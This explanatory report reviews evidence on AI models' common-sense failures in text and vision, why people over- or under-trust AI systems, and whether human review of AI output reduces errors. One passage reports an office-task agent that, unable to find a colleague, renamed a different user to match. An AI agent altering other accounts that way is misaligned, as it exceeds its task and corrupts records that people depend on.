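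Longer reasoning improved the overall scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about three percentage points, but its effect varied widely between categories. Claude's accuracy rose by 33 points on questions about what people mean in a social situation and fell by 20 points on questions that depend on exactly what a word or phrase applies to. GPT-5.4 gained 27 points on the social questions and lost 27 on simple physics. Tang's explanation for the losses is that longer reasoning can lead a model to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

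These differences between categories are less reliable than they look, because each category has only five questions. The paper reports ten attempts per question but also a total of 300 answers per model, which would mean three attempts. If there were three, each category score is based on 15 answers, and a fall of 27 points is a difference of four answers.

Tang describes the BrainBench questions as trivial for people, but did not formally test anyone on them. People may find such questions harder than the question writers expect. On *SimpleBench*, a similar set of trick questions about space, time and social situations, nine people averaged 84%, according to Epoch AI. If people did equally well on BrainBench, the best model would be only slightly behind them.

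GPT-5.4 was 31 points more accurate than GPT-4o, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models. The 80.3% figure reflects the state of the art in early 2026. This kind of mistake is still worth checking for, particularly in a cheaper or older model that an organisation still uses.

### Seeing what is in a picture

The largest remaining gap on easy questions is in vision. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about images, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. The researchers kept only questions that three people, working independently, all answered correctly, and removed any that a model could answer from the text alone.

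They then counted a question as solved if a model got it right on any of three attempts. This standard is generous, close to the opposite of the one in Humanity's First Exam. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions, and the weakest solved 24%. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. The models did much better at other visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved 83.4% of the questions that ask for fine distinctions between similar things.

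Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already found easy, so GPT-6 Astra's failure on a third of the test doesn't mean it would fail on a third of all the pictures people might show it. The results do show that there are many visual questions that three ordinary people all get right and the best models get wrong three times in a row. Kelly and colleagues add that letting models reason for longer helps far less with images than with text. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts.

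A shop might use a general-purpose model to count stock from photographs, or an insurer might use one to describe the damage to a car. A model's fluent description of a scene is poor evidence that it has counted the objects correctly.

### Judgement in longer work

Most of these tests consist of separate questions, but businesses increasingly use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Small errors can then add up. If a model gets each step of a 23-step job right 97% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about half the time, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects them.

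Agents complete software tasks with far more than 23 steps, so they must be finding and fixing many of their own mistakes. This is fairly easy in software because a faulty program often crashes or fails a test. But an agent that has misunderstood what its user wanted may get no such signal.

An essay by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, describes failures from a test of agents on 175 office tasks. One agent had to write its answers to a file whose name ended in ".docx", but it put plain text in the file because it didn't infer that the name called for a Word document. Another needed to ask a colleague something on the company's chat system but couldn't find them, so it renamed a different user to match. The best model completed 24% of the tasks. The essay dates from around the end of 2024, and agents have improved greatly since.

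Recent evaluations find fewer blunders of this kind but still find weak judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task with no answer that a computer could check.

According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests but said a fuller understanding will take much more work.

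Companies that build the models have found uneven results in their own work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% at launching one, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

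A success rate near 50% on tasks of two to four hours seems hard to reconcile with METR's 27-hour horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's figure badly overstates what AI can do in real work, because tests with automatic marking favour tidy tasks and real work is messier. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI and METR used different tasks and different sets of models. But it suggests that a 27-hour horizon doesn't guarantee that a model can do three days of an employee's work.

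Models can score poorly on professional work for reasons other than a lack of common sense. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark tests agents on preparing tax work, which includes spotting things the client has overlooked. The best model passed 10.8% of attempts, but an attempt had to satisfy 95% of a marking scheme to pass, and tax work requires a lot of specialist knowledge. Designing a useful test of an AI system also takes expertise, and most people with plenty of common sense could not do it.

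Misjudging what somebody wants is closer to the everyday meaning of lacking common sense. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that came top in Humanity's First Exam, as able to solve extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, though he adds that most of the feedback on the model has been negative.

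### Missing understanding or unreliable use

Researchers explain these failures in two ways. Marcus and Davis think the models lack something basic. In their view, common sense depends on reasoning about things that persist over time and interact in space, and models do not reliably learn to do this from large amounts of text and video. Davis found that one model of the time gave answers that seemed to imply an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth. It also confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing. Marcus and Davis accept that developers can correct any one of these mistakes, and that newer models no longer made the specific errors GPT-3 made in 2020. But they argue that new examples keep appearing because nobody has solved the underlying problem.

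The other explanation is that models have the knowledge but don't always use it. Tang takes this view of the rental-car question. The models have information about cars and repairs that implies a car must be present, but they follow the much more common link between short distances and walking. People make similar mistakes when they are hurried or distracted, which is why trick questions work on them.

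In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of earlier studies, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) find evidence of both fundamental failures and unstable performance. They call a failure fundamental if it comes from the way a model works and affects many tasks. One proposed cause is that language models learn by predicting the next word, which rewards the usual continuation even when the situation is unusual. Another is that models learn mainly from text, without handling objects or seeing the results of their actions. Performance is unstable when a model seems competent until somebody changes the wording. In the survey's example, models such as o1-mini could pass many of the standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs that GPT-4 struggled with, but small changes to the questions could still make them fail.

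The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, since a fundamental weakness can also show up as instability, but they suggest different remedies. If a model has the knowledge, reminders, repeated attempts and better tools should prevent many mistakes. Otherwise, these measures will help with some examples but not with similar ones.

### Evidence that could separate them

One way to test the explanations is to ask about the same piece of knowledge in several ways. For the rental car, a researcher could give a model these prompts many times each:

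- the original question about whether to walk or drive
- a direct question about whether the agency needs to have the car back on its premises
- the original question with a general reminder to consider where each object has to end up
- a new question with the same structure, such as how to get a hired bicycle back to a shop next door.

A model that answers the direct question correctly but fails the original has at least some of the knowledge. If the reminder then prevents most failures, and works equally well for bicycles, boats and lawnmowers, the model's main problem is using what it knows. If the model needs a separate correction for each object, Marcus and Davis have the better explanation. The direct question isn't enough to test this, because a model might have learned that sentence about rental cars without being able to use it for anything else.

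The strongest existing sign of unused ability comes from comparing two set-ups in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its earlier reasoning between steps. The two runs used different settings for how much the model reasoned, but the higher score came from the lower setting. A test with only the first set-up would not have shown that the model could solve nearly all the environments.

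In Humanity's First Exam, the top five models solved every family at least once, which also suggests that they had the necessary abilities, but a single success is weak evidence when there are few possible answers. A model that chose at random between "walk" and "drive" would be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. In HumanSightBench, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra failed nearly three quarters of the counting questions on all three attempts, which looks much more like a missing ability than a lapse.

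Improvement on questions that developers have never seen counts against the idea that they only correct famous mistakes one at a time, because such fixes should hardly change scores on new questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress on the exam over the six months before its release, and Rojas reports that 432 of the prompts remain private, so developers could not have trained their models on those.

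Two things weaken that evidence. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that particular older models had failed, so those models were bound to look worse than models not used in the selection. The types of question also came from well-known failures, and developers may have trained their models on many similar questions. The same progress on new types of question would be more convincing.

On present evidence, the second explanation fits the best models' mistakes with text better, but their mistakes in counting objects in pictures look like a real gap in ability. The conclusion about text is tentative because nobody has yet tested the latest models on a large set of new common-sense questions and properly compared their results with people's.

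Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, which may provide some of the missing evidence. The invitation is open until 15 December 2026. The number of questions people tried before finding one that models got wrong, and whether that number rises with each new model, would be more informative than the winning questions, which will only confirm that models still fail.

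## Why do people trust a system beyond what it has shown it can do?

A student who can solve hard physics problems can almost certainly do long division. People often make inferences like this about each other, and they are usually right. This inference is much less safe with a machine, because a general-purpose model that can prove a theorem may still miscount the mugs in a photograph. People make it anyway, which is one of several reasons they rely on systems for work the systems have never shown they can do. They also give up on good systems too quickly, sometimes for the same reason.

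### Why the inference works for people

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the questions a teacher could ask about a subject, yet a good mark is strong evidence that a student understands it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, each of which produces a regular pattern of mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

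An exam written for people is a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, it may answer every exam question correctly and still fail to use the concept.

A pocket calculator can find a square root, but nobody expects it to write a letter, because its keys make it obvious that it only handles numbers. A general-purpose model accepts questions about almost anything and answers them all in the same fluent style, so its users have little except its earlier answers to judge where its ability ends.

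### How a better model can give worse results

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a model get some questions right or wrong affects how likely people think it is to answer another question correctly. They call this relationship the "human generalisation function".

On a fixed test, the mix of questions is the same for every model. When a model is in use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Let *t*(*x*, *f*) be 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score in use is the sum over all questions of

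*h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*),

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of question *x* among those that people give to model *f*. A model that answers every question at least as well as its rival can never score lower on the fixed test. In use it can, because its better answers may encourage people to ask it things it can't do.

The paper gives an example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose each model's user has 100 questions of each of the three types. The first user realises the model can only do arithmetic and gives it only those 100 questions, which it answers correctly. The second user sees the other model solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all of mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. It answers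 200 correctly. In use, the more capable model is therefore right 67% of the time, compared with 100% for the weaker one.

The second user still has more correct answers than the first, but whether that user is better off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a correct answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts *c*, the first user gains 100 and the second gains 200 − 100*c*. The better model therefore gives the worse result whenever a mistake does more harm than a correct answer does good.

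To find out how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, they could be badly wrong. Some respondents saw a correct answer to an economics question and became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. Others saw a model correctly track players swapping positions in a football match and expected it to get an almost identical question right, but it failed.

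Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the results of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379.

GPT-4's last place is weaker evidence than it sounds. The other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392, so the differences were small. The researchers estimated people's beliefs with BERT, an older language model they had trained on the survey answers, and did not ask people about these particular models. The scoring also adjusts for how often each model is wrong, so it measures how well expectations fitted the results, not whether GPT-4's users would get more wrong answers. All eight models date from 2023–24, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey with the models of late 2026. But other experiments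 have tested the main idea, that people judge a machine as they would judge a person.

### Judging a machine by what people find hard

The closest of these tests is in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), which used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its mistakes were almost unrelated to how hard people found the problems.

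Participants then predicted whether a randomly chosen person, or ChatGPT, would solve particular problems. For every 10 percentage points harder a problem was for people, participants' estimates of the chance of success were about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. They seem to have realised that human difficulty was less useful for predicting ChatGPT's success, but they should have ignored it almost completely. They also raised their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem than an easy one.

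A second experiment tested whether experience would correct this. Participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to the AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The problems were either blue or green. People succeeded on 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. The best policy is to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each colour, this policy succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI. After all 60 rounds, 34% of participants who had used a human-like version of the AI still chose it for everything.

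Dreyfuss and Raux explain this excess trust with a model of a firm that treats ability as a single quantity. When the firm sees the AI beat people at hard tasks, it concludes that the AI has more ability and must therefore beat them at easy tasks too. Such a firm always ends up using the AI for both kinds of task or for neither, even when using it for only one would be more profitable.

People also seem to expect a machine's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate how well either another person or an AI had done on the same questions. Participants who received no feedback guessed that the AI had outscored them by 3.0 points out of 12, and that another person had outscored them by only 0.8. Participants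 who saw the real scores after every set of questions still expected the AI's results in different subjects to be more closely linked than a person's, although the researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar strengths and weaknesses.

People who infer broad competence from success at one narrow task commit the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that what is true of a part must be true of the whole. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a system that detects pneumonia on chest scans. Users may assume that it is good at diagnosis in general, when it could fail on rarer diseases or on images from other groups of patients. The assumption would be reasonable for a radiologist, because a person who can recognise pneumonia has learned to read chest X-rays. The networks described earlier could not reliably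 recognise even pneumonia at a new hospital.

### Beliefs that carry over to the next task

People have many chances to make this mistake with general-purpose models, since one program may correct a letter, plan a trip and read a photograph within a few minutes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much a belief formed in one task affects the next. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on three tasks of ten questions each. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each participant did the tasks in one of the six possible orders.

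Before each task and after every answer, participants stated how likely they thought the AI was to be right. If a participant's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3–4 points higher at the start of the next. This could partly be because some people are more optimistic than others. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task, which the researchers controlled, also predicted the next starting belief, as long as the analysis left out participants' stated beliefs.

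Biswas and colleagues apply a strict standard by treating any carry-over as irrational. A person who has just watched a model do well has learned something about it, so it may be sensible to expect slightly more of it elsewhere. In this experiment the expectation was misleading because the researchers had set the model's accuracy on each task separately.

Participants also changed their beliefs too slowly within a task. The standard for comparison is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence. If someone holds a belief *b* as firmly as if they had already seen *w* answers, and then sees *k* correct answers out of *n*, their new belief should be

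(*w* × *b* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*).

Suppose the loan officer has been using a general-purpose model to summarise employers' letters, and now asks it to read figures from photographs of payslips. The officer expects it to be right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as strongly as if the model had already read eight out of ten payslips correctly. The model then gets only four of the next ten right. Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of (8 + 4) / (10 + 10), or 60%.

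In the experiment, people adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. An officer who did the same would end up at 70%, which is 10 points above the rule's answer, although the model has been right about only 40% of the payslips. If the officer then gave the model a third kind of work, those extra 10 points would tend to raise the starting belief there too.

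Participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer for them, while those who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to. People who generally trusted automation also started with a higher estimate of the AI's accuracy, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

The participants at least saw the correct answer after every question, which users in many jobs never do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions without revealing the true diagnoses. The match between people's trust and the AI's accuracy did not steadily improve from the first case to the last. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning would predict this, because people received no feedback.

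### Descriptions and fluent wording

A user's first belief about a system often comes from an advertisement, a colleague or the name of the product. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models to work with. An introductory page either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. For example, some people using GPT-3.5 read that they had GPT-5.

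Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. They then used it to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Afterwards, the difference between the two groups' ratings was smaller but had not disappeared. The quality of their work depended on which model they had actually used, and the description had no effect on it.

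The description did change how people worked. In the task with the initials, people who had read a description that overstated their model's ability submitted phrases about twice as similar to the model's suggestions. They seem to have relied on it more, although this did not make their work measurably worse in this task.

How much people's opinion of a model changed after they used it was related to whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in using it, but not to the quality of what they had produced. Part of that link may exist only because people who liked the model answered every question about it favourably. But the result suggests that a team's enthusiasm after a trial is a poor measure of the quality of the work the system helped them do.

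A model's style can also raise expectations. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users mistake polished writing for reliability. A person's hesitation often shows that they are unsure, but a language model can state an invented fact as confidently as a true one, so its tone is a poor guide to accuracy. Language models also tend to agree with their users, who may take this as confirmation that they were right.

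The experiment with blue and green problems measured how much presentation matters. In the human-like version, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the researchers described it as an agent that did things. For a second group, they removed these features and called it a "black box". In that group, 15% of participants chose the AI for everything, compared with 34% in the first group, and 73% found the best policy, compared with 55%. These figures are imprecise because each group had fewer than 60 people. The researchers also changed several features at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from wording alone.

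### Explanations as a sign of competence

A colleague's clear explanation of why an answer is right is usually good evidence that they understand the subject. Many general-purpose models now write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and display either the steps or a summary of them. Producing these steps often makes the answer more accurate, but studies that Lack and colleagues cite have found that the steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

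Lack and colleagues argue that users treat these steps like an expert's reasoning and stop weighing the evidence themselves. Their paper is theoretical but draws on experiments with earlier kinds of explanation. In medicine, explanations have made clinicians give more weight to a system's advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In one study, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

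Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example or edit one. When asked only whether something was an example, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

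These models date from 2024–25, and the best current ones make far fewer such mistakes. The argument also depends on people being able to use the concepts they can define, which isn't always true. Many people could define a sonnet but would struggle to write one. Still, we would be surprised if someone explained a simple rhyme scheme and then couldn't find a rhyme, which is why a correct explanation from a model gives users more confidence than it should.

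### Attention after a long run of success

People may also stop checking a system because it has nearly always been right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on this in 2010 and concluded that people with several things to do at once shift their attention from a reliable automated task to their other work. They found the problem among experts as well as beginners.

This is one cause of automation bias, which leads people to follow wrong recommendations (errors of commission) and to miss things because the system did not flag them (errors of omission). Time pressure makes both more likely, since careful checking may take almost as long as doing the work by hand. Experience in the field can offer some protection. Lack and colleagues describe experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which AI explanations increased automation bias among members of the public, while experienced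 doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

Paying less attention to a reliable system is partly reasonable. An officer who checks every output of a system that is right 99% of the time will find, on average, one mistake per hundred checks, and that time may be more useful elsewhere. But a good run on ordinary cases reveals little about unusual ones. Suppose that 2% of applications are unusual and that the system gets every one of them wrong. The chance that 50 applications in a row include no unusual case is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so more than a third of officers would see no such failure in their first 50 cases and might have stopped checking before one arrived.

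People may rarely check an answer even when checking takes only a click. Google often puts an AI-written summary above its search results, with links to its sources. According to research that Lack and colleagues cite, people follow those links in less than 1% of cases. We can't tell from this figure how often trust is the reason, because people often search for things that don't matter much to them.

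### When people reject good systems

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for what looks like the opposite of over-trust. As *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, people stop using a simple algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Later research, including a 2019 paper by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, described "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

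One difference between the two cases is whether people had seen the system fail. The trivia players who expected the AI to beat them by three points had no information about its results. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants saw an AI miss people in images before rating its performance. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered the rating by about 30 points, and missing someone who was easy to see lowered it by about another 12, so most of the penalty was for missing anyone at all.

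Mistakes that a person would not make can be especially damaging to trust. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real exchanges in which a chatbot that gives parenting advice answered uselessly, sometimes in stranger ways than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to fit the seat and a discussion of baby food are both useless, but the second seems much more foolish. After seeing the more reasonable kind of mistake, 49% of participants chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after seeing the stranger kind. Overall, most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so many of these parents turned down a good source of advice.

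Anthis and colleagues expected to find the same effect with a tool that draws diagrams, but they mostly didn't. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Those who had seen it fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen it fail at complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failures on simple diagrams did lower what participants said they expected from AI, but this had no clear effect on their bids.

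The results may differ from those of the parenting experiment because the diagram participants knew more about the tool. They saw ten attempts and a summary of the error rate, so they didn't have to guess the tool's quality from the kind of mistake it made. The parents saw only failures and weren't told how often the chatbot was right. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with unusual weaknesses if they can see clearly what those weaknesses are.

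The bids also show both distrust and slow learning. Participants bid an average of 27 cents for a chance to use the tool after a demonstration in which it failed once in ten tries, 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. If the tool had worked as often for them as it did in the demonstration, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They undervalued the tool most when it failed least, and they lowered their bids by only 6 cents when its value fell by 20. They may have bid low partly because they doubted their own skill, since success also depended on the instructions they wrote.

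People also tend to expect more of a machine when a question has a factual answer than when it seems to be a matter of taste or personal judgement. Their reliance depends too on whether someone has described the system as an expert or a novice, and on whether they can override its result. People are therefore most likely to trust an algorithm too much when it is new, comes with a strong recommendation and answers factual questions. They are most likely to trust it too little after it makes a visible mistake, especially a strange one, if they don't know its overall record.

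Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that judging machines by human standards could help explain why people trust or distrust them. A loan officer who has seen a model summarise a difficult contract may trust it to read payslips, which look easier. A colleague who has seen it misread a payslip may refuse to use it for contracts. Both are using the model's performance on one task to predict its performance on the other, and the bank would have to test it on both tasks to find out whether they are right.

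## Does having a person check the output solve the problem?

Organisations often guard against a system's mistakes by having a person check its output before acting on it. The loan officer who read the employer's letter shows how this is meant to work. In experiments, people who work with a system do better on average than people working alone, but often worse than the system alone.

### What a reviewer needs

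The argument for human review is that a person can supply context the system lacks. Designers can't anticipate every unusual case, but a person can deal with each one as it turns up. To do this, the reviewer needs:

- information the system did not use, such as the employer's letter
- the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones
- enough time to look into the case
- the authority to refuse the output.

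An officer who sees only the score and the figures behind it has little basis for disagreeing with the model. Checking also takes time. At two minutes each, 10,000 applications would take one officer about 333 hours, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work. If the bank allows 20 seconds per application, the officer will rarely open a letter.

If a general-purpose model has already read the letter, the officer has less information to add. The model may also produce a ten-page report, which takes much longer to check than a single score.

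### When review adds mistakes

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 60 of the errors, but also wrongly changes 2% of the 9,900 correct outputs, which adds 198 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 40 + 198 = 238, even though the reviewer corrected most of the system's errors and left 98% of the correct outputs alone.

In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

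*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Review reduces errors only if *w* is less than *ce*/(1 − *e*). The table applies this condition to a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors.

| System's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors after review, if *w* is 2% | *w* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 580 | 6.7% |
| 500 | 390 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 238 | 0.61% |
| 10 | 204 | 0.06% |

This reviewer helps if the system is wrong in more than about 3.2% of cases and does harm if the system's error rate is lower. As a system improves, its reviewers have to become much more careful not to change correct outputs.

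The bank could also ask the officer to review only the cases most likely to be wrong. If 500 of the 10,000 cases contained 50 of the errors, the same officer would correct 30 and introduce 9, reducing the total from 100 to 79. But the bank would need a way to find those 500 cases, and a model's scores often don't show that a case is unusual.

These totals also count all mistakes equally, but one default costs the bank as much as ten repaid loans earn. The bank is therefore better off if it blocks 60 loans that would have defaulted and refuses 198 good ones, but worse off if it approves 60 more good applicants and 198 who then default.

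### Experiments that combined people with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

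The researchers expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or machine, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). On the measures these experiments used, letting the stronger of the two work alone would have been better on average.

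Results varied widely between experiments, and two factors explained part of the variation. The first was the type of task. Combinations of person and machine did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as a loan officer does. They did slightly better when people created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it came from only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

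The second factor was who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that gave people similar AI advice on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
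| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the people and the AI made errors independently, someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the hotel reviews. The bird-watchers came close to this, but the review-readers did not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

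That is plausible, but part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. People who give some weight to their own opinion tend to end up between their own accuracy and the AI's. When the AI is much more accurate than they are, they will fall short of it even if they are no worse than anyone else at judging its advice.

Organisations tend to automate a task when the system does it better than their staff, but in the experiments, giving a person the final say was most likely to lower performance in such cases. However, the experiments may understate what reviewers can do at work, because many used short tasks in which the person had no extra information. They also could not include jobs that neither a person nor an AI can do alone.

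### Newer evidence on general-purpose models

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older, narrow systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers available by 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (−0.35).

The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 54 experiments tested the AI alone. Leaving out the eight with the most unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20. AI agents did most of the review, including finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on a competitor's model agreed with 90% of the decisions it rechecked at the first stage and 83% at the second. It found no wrong numbers in another sample of 30 papers.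 These checks are small, but the result matches the earlier one, which people produced by hand from almost entirely different studies.

Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments in which the researchers fixed such a division in advance, and the small gain in those could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the newer comparison doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, because the experiments with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

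McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested a hiring algorithm that made no recommendation in some cases, so that the manager had to decide. They did this because a manager may know something from an interview that the algorithm does not, and may follow good and bad recommendations alike. Companies usually design a hiring algorithm to give the best recommendation it can on every applicant, as though managers would always follow it.

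In one online experiment, each participant made 25 decisions about hypothetical job applicants with help from one of several algorithms. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than people without help and better than the best algorithm alone. This shows that a person and an algorithm together can do better than either alone when the advice is designed around the person receiving it. However, the task was simulated, and a real company would have to learn when its own managers are unsure.

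Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the data from the 2024 study and linked better joint performance by people and AI to experiments where people learned whether their decisions had been right, particularly when the AI also explained its advice. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of how expertise develops.

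### Who gets the blame

A reviewer may know that an output is wrong and still accept it, because rejecting it carries a personal risk. Evidence that recommendations affect people this way comes from Kentucky, where judges decide whether defendants must pay bail to leave jail before trial.

Since March 2011, the state had been scoring defendants with a hand-written rule. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists its 12 questions, such as whether the defendant has a local address or has missed a court date before. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Judges saw the level but not the score. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, so any change in the judges' decisions was unlikely to come from better predictions.

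Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it, before and after the law. Lenient decisions for those just below rose by about 40%. Some of that increase might have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law told them to consider it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the cut-off.

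Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needed a score to see that they were low risk, yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points.

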